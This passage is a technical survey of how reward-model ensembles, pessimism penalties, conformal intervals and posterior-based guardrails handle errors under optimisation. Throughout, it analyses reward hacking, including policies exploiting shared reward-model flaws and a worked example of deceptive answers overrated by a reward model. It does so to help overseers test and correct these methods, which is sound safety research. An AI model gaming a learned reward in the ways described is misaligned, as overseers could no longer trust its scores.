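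Yekutieli found the same pattern in a simulation with 100,000 parameters, of which a significance test selected 932. With the correct prior, 95% credible intervals covered 95.3% of the selected parameters. With a flat prior, they covered 95.1% of all the parameters but only 65.4% of the selected ones. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) likewise reports that selection makes the prior matter more and coverage at fixed true values much less stable. Suppose an answer's true reward is −2, its score has a standard error of 1, the prior is flat, and the trainer keeps only answers with positive scores. Whenever this answer is kept, its 90% credible interval starts above −1.645 and so excludes −2.

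Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* when a posterior needs correcting for selection. If a company tests many different product changes and launches the winners, the true effects and the data vary together, and the posterior needs no correction. If it tests a single change many times and keeps only the successful runs, the posterior does need correcting. Similarly, a trainer who scores many answers with one reward model needs no correction, provided the prior describes those answers, but a trainer who tries many reward models on one answer and reports the most favourable score does.

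Their own method is less suitable for oversight. It estimates the prior from past experiments but shrinks extreme results very little, to preserve strong signals. When the standard error and prior standard deviation are both 1, a normal prior shrinks a score of 10 to 5, while their formula shrinks it only to 9.6. That makes sense for product tests, where a huge effect is occasionally real, but in a search against a reward model, the most extreme scores are the most suspicious.

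The Bayesian argument also requires that the choice of answers depend on nothing relevant beyond the preference data D. A policy pretrained on text may have learned which arguments people tend to believe without checking, and D may not contain this information. If that knowledge affects which answers the policy writes, the posterior no longer correctly describes the uncertainty about their rewards, even with a perfect prior.

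### Ensembles against a known reward

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on whether ensembles resist this kind of search. It uses a design from Leo Gao and others in which a large reward model, called the gold reward, replaces human judges. The gold reward labels the training comparisons and later scores the optimised policy. The true reward is therefore known, but it is another network's output.

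The gold model had 7 billion weights, the policy 1.4 billion, and most of the learned reward models only 44 million. Five reward models, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds, made up an ensemble. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

- the mean;
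- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimised, meaning its gold reward eventually fell as n grew. The other two showed no overoptimisation.

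The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Trainers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its coefficient controls how strongly the policy can pursue reward. The two cautious objectives reduced overoptimisation without this penalty and stopped it with a coefficient of 0.01. Stopping it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

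None of this tests coverage, since Coste and colleagues judged the objectives mainly by the gold score of the resulting policy. A policy can score well even when the bounds used to select its answers are usually false. Suppose that, under the worst-case rule, each of five members is equally likely to score an answer too high or too low, independently of the others. All five are then too high for one answer in 32, so the lowest score is a 97% lower bound for a typical answer. But when the rule selects from 100 equally good answers, the selected answer has a false bound 96% of the time. With 12,500 candidates, a false bound is close to certain unless differences in quality dominate the choice, yet the rule still gave good policies with that many candidates.

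### Members that share a mistake

Flipping labels at random creates errors that an ensemble can average out. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, where errors can be systematic, and reached a more negative conclusion. They compared five reward models that differed only in their random fine-tuning seed with five that also differed in their pretraining seed.

The next table is for their reward models with 3 billion weights, applied to summarising forum posts. One model picks the best of n summaries, and other models then score its choice.

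| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappears when differently pretrained models score the outputs. Scoring with models that share the same pretraining exposes less than half of that inflation. An error bar based on disagreement among these models would therefore be too short, and increasingly so as n grows. The real inflation may be even larger, because the differently pretrained models learned from the same preferences.

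More varied ensembles chose better summaries. Each method picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model then scored that pick against an ordinary summary. The pick scored higher for 85.3% of prompts when a single model chose, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared pretraining, and 90.0% when they did not. Both ensembles chose by mean score. Subtracting a standard deviation from the mean lowered the last figure to 89.5%, and using the minimum score lowered it to 88.3%. At this model size, the benefit came from averaging, and taking the spread of scores into account did not help. With smaller models, the two cautious rules did slightly better than the mean.

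Reinforcement learning exploited errors shared by all members of an ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality, and became short and omitted numbers after training for factual accuracy. Every member rewarded these habits, so the errors did not show up as disagreement between members. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score from −0.37 to −0.82 even for the more varied ensemble, compared with a drop from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single model.

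The models in both experiments are small and old by now, but a recent theorem explains why the second result should persist. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an ensemble's n members are independent draws from one training process, a policy trained on their mean reward approaches, at a rate of 1/√n, the policy for the average reward over all the models that process could produce. A big enough ensemble therefore removes the problem if that average is right, but if it is biased, the policy converges to the one for the biased reward.

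Their experiments, on summarisation and safety, are relevant to how strongly a method can optimise against a reward model, though they don't test ensembles. At a given distance from the starting policy, best-of-n sampling came close to the highest learned reward possible, while three common training methods fell well short. Better training algorithms would close that gap, but they would also exploit errors in the reward model more efficiently.

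### Does the uncertainty bound the error?

Every penalty on uncertain rewards assumes that large errors come with large reported uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, usefully writes this assumption down:

$$E\big[\,|\hat R(s,a)-R^*(s,a)|\,\big] \le f\big(\sigma_m(s,a),\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big).$$

Here R̂ is the reward the system is trained on, R* is the true reward for action a in situation s, σ_m is the spread of an ensemble's value estimates, and σ_h is the spread of annotators' scores. The function f increases with both spreads. Singha's method divides each action's estimated value by one plus a multiple of the two spreads.

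The inequality alone is a weak constraint, because a large enough f satisfies it whenever the error is bounded. The bound is useful only if f is small when both spreads are near zero. This amounts to assuming that the system makes no confident mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues' list-writing assistant is a counterexample.

The ensemble term, σ_m, also shrinks without R̂ getting any closer to R*. Singha's ensemble learns to predict the reward that the agent receives, including any flaw in it, so its members come to agree on that reward with experience. Singha reports the decline in σ_m in an appendix and relies on the annotators to keep the uncertainty high.

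The experiments simulate those annotators. An agent crosses a grid in which some squares are traps that give a deceptive reward. One of the three annotators gives scores with a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the typical spread among the three is about 0.61 on traps and 0.22 on other squares. The assumption holds because Singha built it into the simulation. If the annotators were all fooled in the same way, σ_h would be no higher on traps than elsewhere and could not be used to detect them.

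The headline result, a 93.6% cut in trap visits, needs some caution. For the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, the paper reports 10 trap visits for its own method in one place and 274 in another. On the smallest grid, the true return was −4.0, exactly the penalty for 40 steps at 0.1 each, so the agent may have avoided the trap by wandering until time ran out. The method also divides each action's value by a term that grows with uncertainty, which favours uncertain actions when values are negative. An action valued at −3 stays at −3 if it has no uncertainty but rises to −1.5 if uncertainty doubles the divisor. Singha's guarantees cover only values of zero or more, but the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

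Evidence from less artificial settings is mixed. Gleave and Irving found a weak correlation between variance and error, which could occur whether the error bars are good or bad. Coste and colleagues' gains with noisy labels suggest that disagreement identifies some of the errors that a search exploits.

Selection can also break the inequality where it holds for ordinary answers. In the example with 100 candidates, the reported standard error is correct and equals 1 for every answer. The average size of an error is 0.80, but the winner's error averages 2.51. No function of the reported uncertainty can be tight for both ordinary answers and winners, because both have the same reported uncertainty.

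### A penalty can help without covering

Under a KL penalty with coefficient κ, the best policy for a learned reward r is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa},$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. An answer whose score is too high by N gets e^(N/κ) times the weight it should. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the resulting loss of true reward, and describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/κ. That is true of the factor in the formula but not always of the loss. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the formula gives a loss of zero.

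If such errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 and κ is 0.25, the optimised policy's answers are overrated by 0.5²/0.25 = 1 on average, and the 97.5% lower bounds on their true reward are too high 52% of the time. Even so, training on the estimated reward raises the true reward as much as training on the exact reward would have with the same κ.

Training does harm when the reward model's errors are concentrated in bad answers. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers has a true reward of −2 but gets a score of 2 from the reward model. Every other answer has a true reward and a score of 0. The ensemble's members disagree somewhat about the overrated answers, and the last column shows what happens if the trainer subtracts 1 from those answers' scores.

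| KL coefficient κ | Share of deceptive answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Share after a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.50 | −1.50 | 5% |
| 0.1 | practically 100% | 2.00 | −2.00 | 96% |

At κ = 0.25, the penalty cuts the share of deceptive answers from 75% to 5%. The penalised score of a deceptive answer is still 1, which is 3 above its true reward, so it is not a valid lower bound. At κ = 0.1, the same penalty barely helps. A penalty of more than 2 would work at any κ because it would put deceptive answers below honest ones, but the penalised score would be a valid lower bound only if the penalty were at least 4. This is because good choices only require bad answers to rank below good ones, while coverage requires each bound to be no higher than that answer's true reward.

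The theory of pessimistic rewards makes the same separation, though less visibly. Hahami and colleagues show that Coste and colleagues' three objectives are limits or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\kappa \log E\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big],$$

where the average is over the reward model's uncertainty about r. A very large κ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the uncertainty is normal with variance σ², the formula gives the mean minus σ²/(2κ). They use the same κ here as in the KL penalty, which they call a choice made for simplicity.

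They don't mention that this choice can correct the total weight the policy gives to answers with uncertain scores. Suppose the policy can write familiar answers, which the reward model scores exactly, or unfamiliar ones, which it scores with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.5. At κ = 0.25 and with no penalty, these errors give the unfamiliar answers as a group e², or about 7.4, times the weight they should have. Subtracting σ²/(2κ), here 0.5, from their scores cancels that factor exactly. However, the policy still favours unfamiliar answers whose errors raise their scores. The unfamiliar answers it writes are overrated by 1 on average before the penalty and by 0.5 after it, and most of their scores remain too high.

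Hahami and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and they stress that the formula helps only if the variance tracks real uncertainty. They also suggest that, in practice, a freely tuned penalty weight may be compensating for miscalibration. Good results from a tuned penalty are therefore no evidence that the error bars are the right length. Even correct error bars don't improve the choice if they are all the same length, as with the 100 equally good answers.

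### Testing at the strength of the search

An overseer has to test the intervals on answers chosen by a search as strong as the one the trainer will use. One way is to have the reward model pick the best of 1, 16, 64 and 256 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, then have people compare each pick with an ordinary answer to the same prompt. These people should have had no part in training the reward model, so that their judgements didn't influence the choice and their errors are not subject to the optimiser's curse. The overseer can then count how often the lower bound on the reward difference was too high at each search strength.

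If selection is exploiting errors, this count will rise with the number of candidates while the reported uncertainty stays about the same. The learned reward and its lower bound will both keep rising after the judges' ratings have levelled off. It is especially useful to compare chosen and ordinary answers with similar reported uncertainty. If the chosen ones have larger errors, the uncertainty does not bound the error under optimisation. A second reward model with different pretraining helps to find the cause. If it gives the chosen answers low rewards, the errors are at least partly specific to the first model, and a more varied ensemble should help. If it also gives them high rewards but the judges rate them poorly, the two models probably share the error.

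Monteiro Paes and colleagues' results also let the overseer make a forecast before any training. The overseer scores answers from the starting policy with both the learned reward and a trusted judge, weights each answer by e^(r/κ), and compares the weighted averages. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates converge slowly when κ is small. If the learned rewards are normal with a standard deviation of three times κ, 10,000 answers carry about as much information as one. The forecast can also miss rare failures. In the example with deceptive answers, a sample of 100 would contain none of them 90% of the time. The overseer would then forecast no harm, even though the policy trained at κ = 0.25 would deceive in three answers out of four.

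## Judging pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Errors in a reward model affect a policy one answer at a time. When a system takes a sequence of actions, overestimating a late action also inflates the estimates for every earlier action that leads to it. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed log, such as hospital records or recorded drives, so the system cannot check such an estimate by trying the action. Pessimism is the usual remedy, as in language model training, but here a theorem gives the exact condition the uncertainty penalty must meet, which is a form of coverage.

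### Values learned from a log

Suppose a task lasts H steps and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The value V of a state is the average total reward a policy collects from there to the end. The action value Q(s, a) is the same average when the system takes action a in state s first. For the best policy, the Bellman equation links them:

$$Q_h(s,a) = E\big[r + V_{h+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_h(s)=\max_a Q_h(s,a),$$

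where h is the step and s′ the next state. An algorithm can start at the last step and work backwards, estimating each average from the logged transitions.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours actions that are rare in the log. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show this with a single-step task in which rewards have noise of variance 1. The average reward of an action tried N times has a standard error of 1/√N, so an action tried once can look excellent by luck. This is the optimiser's curse again, but here the largest overestimates tend to be for the least-tested actions.

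Suppose one action has a true average reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the log, while 20 others have a true average of 0 and appear once each. The trainer subtracts a multiple of each action's standard error from its estimated average and picks the action with the highest result.

| Standard errors subtracted | Chance that every error is within its penalty | Chance of picking a bad action |
|---|---|---|
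| 0 | 0% | 96% |
| 0.5 | practically 0% | 78% |
| 1 | practically 0% | 44% |
| 2 | 38% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.2% |

A bad action costs 1 unit of reward, so the last column is also the average loss.

### What the guarantee requires

Write (𝔹V)(s, a) for the average of r + V(s′), and 𝔹̂ for its estimate from the log. Pessimistic value iteration works backwards with

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = (\hat{\mathbb B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a),$$

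where Γ is the penalty. It clips the result to the range of possible totals and chooses the action with the highest Q̂. Jin and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathbb B_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a) \quad\text{for all } s, a, h \text{ at once.}$$

Whenever this holds, the learned policy π̂ loses at most

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

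compared with the best policy π\*. The expectation follows the best policy's path, so the log needs to cover only the actions that the best policy would take. If the log lacks those too, the bound can exceed H and guarantee nothing.

The proof tracks ι = 𝔹V̂ − Q̂, the amount by which Q̂ falls short of the value it should have given V̂. The loss splits into

$$-\sum_h E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_h E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] \;+\; (\text{a term} \le 0),$$

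where the last term is never positive because π̂ always picks the highest Q̂. The step that uses coverage is

$$-\iota = \hat Q - \mathbb B\hat V \le (\hat{\mathbb B}\hat V - \mathbb B\hat V) - \Gamma \le 0,$$

which stops the sum along the learned policy's path from adding to the loss. (Clipping at zero does no harm, since true values are never negative.) Coverage in the other direction gives ι ≤ 2Γ, which bounds the sum along the best policy's path. The bound has to hold everywhere at once because nobody can say in advance where the learned policy will go.

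Now suppose the errors can be up to k times the penalty. The same algebra gives

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le (k+1)\sum_h E_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h] + (k-1)\sum_h E_{\hat\pi}[\Gamma_h].$$

When k = 1, this is the original guarantee. For any larger k, the loss also depends on the learned policy's path, which may include actions that are rare in the log. If a trainer subtracts three standard errors but each is a third of its proper size, the penalty is equivalent to one correct standard error, so the table's row for 1 applies and the average loss is 0.44 instead of 0.002. As with reward models, though, good choices don't always need coverage. In the row for 2, at least one error exceeds its penalty 62% of the time, but the choice is wrong only 5% of the time.

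Jin and colleagues also work out a penalty for tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. It equals β times the posterior standard deviation from a Bayesian linear regression, so β acts as an inflation factor. Their theorem sets

$$\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}$$

for K logged episodes and an unspecified constant c. With 10 features, 20 steps, 1,000 episodes and ξ = 0.05, β is about 800c, whereas an ordinary 95% credible interval uses 1.96. The gap is so large partly because the posterior treats the next step's value as a known number with noise of variance 1. In fact the algorithm estimated that value from the same log, and it can vary by as much as H. Using separate data for each step reduces the factor d to about √d.

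β is probably much larger than it needs to be. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the simplest worst-case penalty overly pessimistic and describes one that uses the estimated variance of the outcome instead. For an action seen n times, the worst-case penalty is of order H/√n. With H = 20 and n = 100, that is about 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the variance-based penalty is about 0.1 if the outcome's standard deviation is 1.

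The guarantee also assumes that the logged data come from the same process the policy will face. Any policy may have collected the data, even one that changed during collection, but the recorded rewards must be the real ones. If a reward model supplied them, the guarantee applies only to the learned reward.

### How an ensemble's penalty becomes a bonus

With deep networks, practitioners often compute the penalty from the spread of predictions across an ensemble of value networks. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a flaw in the usual way of computing it.

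Each network trains towards a target made of the logged reward plus the next state's value, discounted by a factor γ. With independent targets, network i uses its own estimate, r + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′)), and the trainer subtracts the standard deviation across networks only at the end. With shared targets, every network trains towards the same cautious number,

$$r + \gamma\big(\text{mean}_i\,Q_i(s',\pi(s')) - \text{sd}_i\,Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big).$$

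Ghasemipour and colleagues report that shared targets were the more common choice. Lowering a target in one place can raise the fitted value in another, so shared targets may be less safe than they look, even though they apply the penalty at every step.

A straight-line example shows this. Suppose the log gives values y₁ at x = 1 and y₂ at x = 2, and the policy could choose x = 3, where the fitted line has the value 2y₂ − y₁. If the shared penalty lowers y₁ by 3 and y₂ by 1, the value at x = 3 rises by 1. All the lines pass through the same two lowered points, so they have the same value at x = 3 and there is no spread to subtract. With independent targets, each line is fitted to its own y₁ and y₂. If these vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the lines' values at x = 3 have a standard deviation of √13, about 3.6, which the trainer subtracts.

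Ghasemipour and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely wide networks. Let δ hold the differences between members that come from their random starting weights, and let C describe how strongly the prediction at each next state and action depends on each training target. With M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which carries values back through the log, the penalties are

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{E\big[(M\delta)^2\big]}, \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } M\sqrt{E[\delta^2]}.$$

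The matrix M can have negative entries, so the shared penalty can be negative, which makes it a bonus. The independent penalty cannot be negative because it is a standard deviation.

To see whether this happens easily, they simulated 1,000 small logs of five episodes with five steps each, using linear models, random rewards, and states and actions of 30 dimensions each. They then removed the runs in which training would diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, or at least 22%, the shared penalty was a bonus for at least one of the 25 state-action pairs. The share of individual pairs that got a bonus could be lower, since one was enough to count the run.

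Independent targets guarantee a nonnegative penalty, but Jin and colleagues' theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the error. In the formula above, the independent penalty depends on the starting weights and the states and actions in the log, but not on the recorded rewards. Two logs with the same states and actions would get the same penalty even if one had exact rewards and the other had very noisy ones.

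Independent targets gave much better policies. In one benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, learning from a log of undirected runs with a reward only at the goal. On the two tasks with the largest maze, 64 independent networks scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Four independent networks scored 46.8 and 58.2. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes, although their code differed from the independent version by only two lines. Networks that shared most of their weights were also unreliable on those mazes.

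The difference was smaller on simpler locomotion tasks, where the logs resemble demonstrations. Four networks that shared a target of the mean minus the deviation did worse than a single network, while four that shared the lowest estimate as their target did as well as independent networks. With 64 networks, sharing the lowest estimate did much worse on 7 of 12 tasks.

These scores don't measure coverage, and the settings that produced them suggest that the bounds could not be trusted on their own. In the maze tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the value estimates. If the errors were normal and the spread were correct, an overestimate of more than four standard deviations would occur about once in 30,000 cases. In seven of the nine maze tasks, the best 64-network setting also included a separate term that lowers the value of the policy's actions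 relative to logged ones. They explain that an ensemble can't evaluate poor actions when the log contains none.

### A replication that measured the error bars

Other offline methods learn an ensemble of simulators from the log, train the policy inside it, and subtract the ensemble's disagreement from the reward. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a released system of this kind that Li, Krause and Hutter built for a four-legged robot. The data were ten 20-second recordings with 50 time steps per second and 45 measurements per step.

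The system computes two uncertainties. The aleatoric uncertainty is the average noise its five members predict. The epistemic uncertainty is the standard deviation of the members' central predictions, and only this one is used to penalize the policy. Singh counted how often the prediction error was within one reported standard deviation, which should be 68% of the time for a calibrated normal distribution. The overconfidence factor is the average error divided by the average reported standard deviation, and should be 0.80 for the same distribution.

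The next table gives the aleatoric results for the released model and three that Singh rebuilt. These results come from only four separate stretches of two recordings, which Singh did not use to train the rebuilt models.

| Model | Coverage, 1 step | Coverage up to 100 steps | Overconfidence up to 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt, trained on its own forecasts | 11.7% | 2.2% | 52 |
| The same, with a likelihood loss | 42.8% | 9.8% | 11 |
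| Rebuilt, trained from true inputs | 13.0% | 1.2% | 315 |
| Released | 0.6% | 0.08% | 7,878 |

Singh traced the collapse to the training loss. The code draws a sample from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then squares its distance from the true outcome y. The average of this loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is always smallest at σ = 0. A likelihood loss removes this pressure to shrink σ, and the rebuilt model that used one did best, though its coverage was still poor.

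The epistemic results matter more, because the penalty uses epistemic uncertainty. They cover the released model on 20 stretches from all ten recordings. Singh fitted the multipliers in the last two columns on nine recordings and tested them on the tenth.

| Forecast length, steps | Overconfidence | Coverage | With one multiplier, set at 1 step | With a multiplier for each length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
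| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% | 69% | 69% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% | 51% | 68% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 37% | 68% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 27% | 68% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 21% | 68% |

The multiplier was about 6.6 for one step and about 42 for 368 steps. Even separate multipliers left too many large errors, and at 100 steps, intervals of two standard deviations covered 84% of outcomes instead of 95%. The released model may also have trained on these recordings, since nobody documented its training data. When Singh tried the same repair on rebuilt models, using recordings those models had not seen, it brought coverage close to 68% in only 72 of 180 tests.

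The ensemble's design explains part of the shortfall. The members share 89% of their weights, and at each step the code feeds their average prediction back to all of them. Like shared targets, this averaging removes disagreement before it can build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own prediction, the released model's coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Five separately trained models run the same way reached 60% on the four held-out stretches, and ensembles of three reached 48% in a larger test. The result supports Ghasemipour and colleagues' case for keeping members independent, though it concerns forecasts, not value targets.

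The one-step row is the closest match to the pessimism theorem, which adds up the new error at each step. The longer rows also include errors inherited from earlier steps, and Singh points out that a one-step penalty does not have to cover those again. But coverage was only 16% even at one step, and that test started from real recorded states. The policy trains up to 100 steps into the simulation, in states where nobody can measure the error. The theorem also concerns errors in value, while these are errors in the robot's measurements. Singh trained no policy and could not test predicted returns, because the data lacked the commands that the reward depends on.

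### Can tuning correct the scale?

The released model's disagreement ranked its errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. This ranking would be enough if every error bar were too short by the same factor, because the trainer could multiply the penalty by a constant. But a ranking can be correct even when the error bars are too short by different factors, and then no single constant corrects them all.

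| Choice | Action | Estimated value | Error to allow for | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | B | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | C | 3.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The spreads are in the right order. Subtracting the full errors makes A better than B, by 2 to 1, and C better than D, by 2.5 to 2. If the trainer instead subtracts a weight times the spread, A beats B only when the weight is above 20 and C beats D only when it is below 15, so no single weight gets both choices right.

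Tuning also requires measuring true returns. Ghasemipour and colleagues could do this in simulators. For each of the medium and large mazes, they tried eight combinations of settings at every ensemble size above one, with five runs per combination. Their main results use the best combination for each task. Outside a simulator, each trial requires running a possibly unsafe policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The weight with the best average return may also penalize rare, harmful actions too little, because these actions hardly affect the average.

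A tuned weight may also stop working after the model is retrained. When Singh applied one model's multipliers to another model, coverage changed by clearly more than ten percentage points in 52 of 72 tests.

### Conformal intervals for a policy's return

A trainer who can't run the candidate policies might estimate their returns from the log. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) distinguishes intervals for a policy's average return, which most earlier work addressed, from intervals for an individual return. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) constructs intervals for individual returns in tasks with no fixed end. If individual returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a 90% interval for one return has to extend about 3.3 on each side of the mean, however long the log is.

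Their method first learns a distribution of returns from part of the log. For each held-out starting point, it adds up k observed rewards and uses a draw from the learned distribution in place of the remaining rewards. The error score is the distance between this total and the predicted value, and a high quantile of the scores sets the interval's width.

The held-out actions came from the old policy, so the method resamples them in proportion to a density ratio w. This compares how likely each starting state and sequence of actions is under the new and old conditions:

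$$w \propto \rho \, q_1 \, q_2 \cdots q_k.$$

Here ρ is the starting state's probability under the new conditions divided by its probability in the log. Each q is the new policy's probability of taking one of the k actions divided by the old policy's probability of taking that action.

With unlimited held-out data, Gan and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,E|\hat w-w| - \sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,E[\bar W]},$$

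where 1 − α is the stated level, L the highest density of the return, and W̄ the largest distance, over all states, between the true and learned return distributions. If the estimated ratios are off by 0.2 on average, a 90% interval loses 10 points of guaranteed coverage. With γ = 0.8, W̄ = 0.1 and the normal returns above, the last term takes away another 18 points at k = 1 or 11 points at k = 5. The guarantee is then 62% or 69%, though actual coverage may be higher.

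Increasing k reduces reliance on the learned distribution but makes the ratios harder to estimate. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of five actions, their combined ratio is 32. Nobody can compute the error in ŵ from the log, because w is unknown. When the log records the probability of every action, the product of the action ratios is exact and only the ratio for the starting states needs estimating.

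In two small simulated tasks, coverage was close to 90% for every k from 1 to 5, while intervals taken directly from the learned distribution covered too little. The new policies differed only mildly from the old ones. For example, one changed the chances of moving between two states from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.7. The theorem also requires the old policy to take every action in every state with some minimum probability, which excludes the untried actions that make pessimism necessary. Gan and colleagues leave policy optimisation to future work, so a trainer who computes intervals for several policies and keeps the best still faces the optimiser's curse.

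### Checking a pessimistic policy

The proof of the pessimism theorem shows that if the penalty covers the errors, the learned policy's pessimistic value is no higher than its true average return. An overseer who can allow a small supervised trial can test this directly by comparing the two. If the average return is clearly below the pessimistic value, the penalty is too small somewhere on the policy's path. A return above it is weaker evidence, because a huge penalty would also produce that result.

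Without a trial, the overseer can hide most of the log's examples of some actions, retrain, and compare the new estimates of r + V̂(s′) with averages over groups of similar cases in the hidden data, since single outcomes are too noisy. If the penalties are too small, the errors will exceed them most often for the actions with the fewest remaining examples. For an ensemble, the overseer should also evaluate the same policy with and without the penalty to check whether the penalty raises the value of any action.

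## Blocking actions or deferring to people on the strength of a posterior

A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate of a doubtful action but still takes it if the alternatives look worse. A guardrail blocks the action when the chance of harm is too high, and a deferring system asks a person first. The last two depend on the tail of the posterior, which holds the unlikely but alarming possibilities. Error bars can be accurate enough to rank answers and still be far too short in the tail.

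### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, the committee's average estimate of the chance of harm can be much too low. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the right member's.

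Their guardrail applies this idea to a list of theories with unequal weights. Let w₀(i) be the prior weight of theory i and wₜ(i) its posterior weight after t observations. The guardrail keeps every theory that is still plausible, finds the highest probability of harm that any of them gives the action, and blocks the action if this exceeds a threshold. It fails if it discards the true theory, i\*, too early. The key result limits how often that can happen. If i\* has positive prior weight, then for any δ between 0 and 1,

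$$P\big(w_t(i^*) \ge \delta\, w_0(i^*) \ \text{ for all } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The proof follows the quantity Wₜ = 1/wₜ(i\*), which rises when the truth loses weight. Let p_j(z) be the probability that theory j gives to the next observation z, given the past. Bayes' rule turns Wₜ into

$$W_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_j w_t(j)\,p_j(z)}{w_t(i^*)\,p_{i^*}(z)}.$$

Since z really occurs with probability p_{i\*}(z), that factor cancels when we average over z:

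$$E[W_{t+1}] \le \frac{1}{w_t(i^*)}\sum_j w_t(j)\sum_z p_j(z) = \frac{1}{w_t(i^*)} = W_t.$$

So Wₜ never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value. If the probability were higher, someone who bought a share at price W₀ and sold it when the price reached cW₀ would make a profit on average, which is impossible when the price never rises on average. Setting c = 1/δ completes the proof, because Wₜ reaches W₀/δ exactly when the truth's weight falls to δ times its prior weight.

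The set of theories with wₜ(i) ≥ δw₀(i) therefore contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever theory on the list is true. This honest coverage over the whole list holds at all times simultaneously, starting from the first observation, and requires neither an inflation factor nor independent observations. An ordinary 95% credible set has no such guarantee, because it can leave out a true theory with a small prior weight before any data arrive.

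The result requires realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations, using the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. That bound holds only after enough data, and the amount needed depends on the unknown truth, so the bound is "dishonest" in the statistical sense.

### What the guarantee costs

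Bengio and colleagues use one cutoff, α, for all theories, and it must be below δw₀(i\*). If the true theory's prior weight, w₀(i\*), is one in a million and δ is 0.05, the guardrail has to keep every theory with a posterior weight above 5 in 100 million. There could be almost 20 million such theories, and any one of them can block an action. An action could be blocked even though its average probability of harm under the posterior is only about 0.000005%.

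One in a million is also a generous prior weight. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, the weight falls to about one in a million after 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text.

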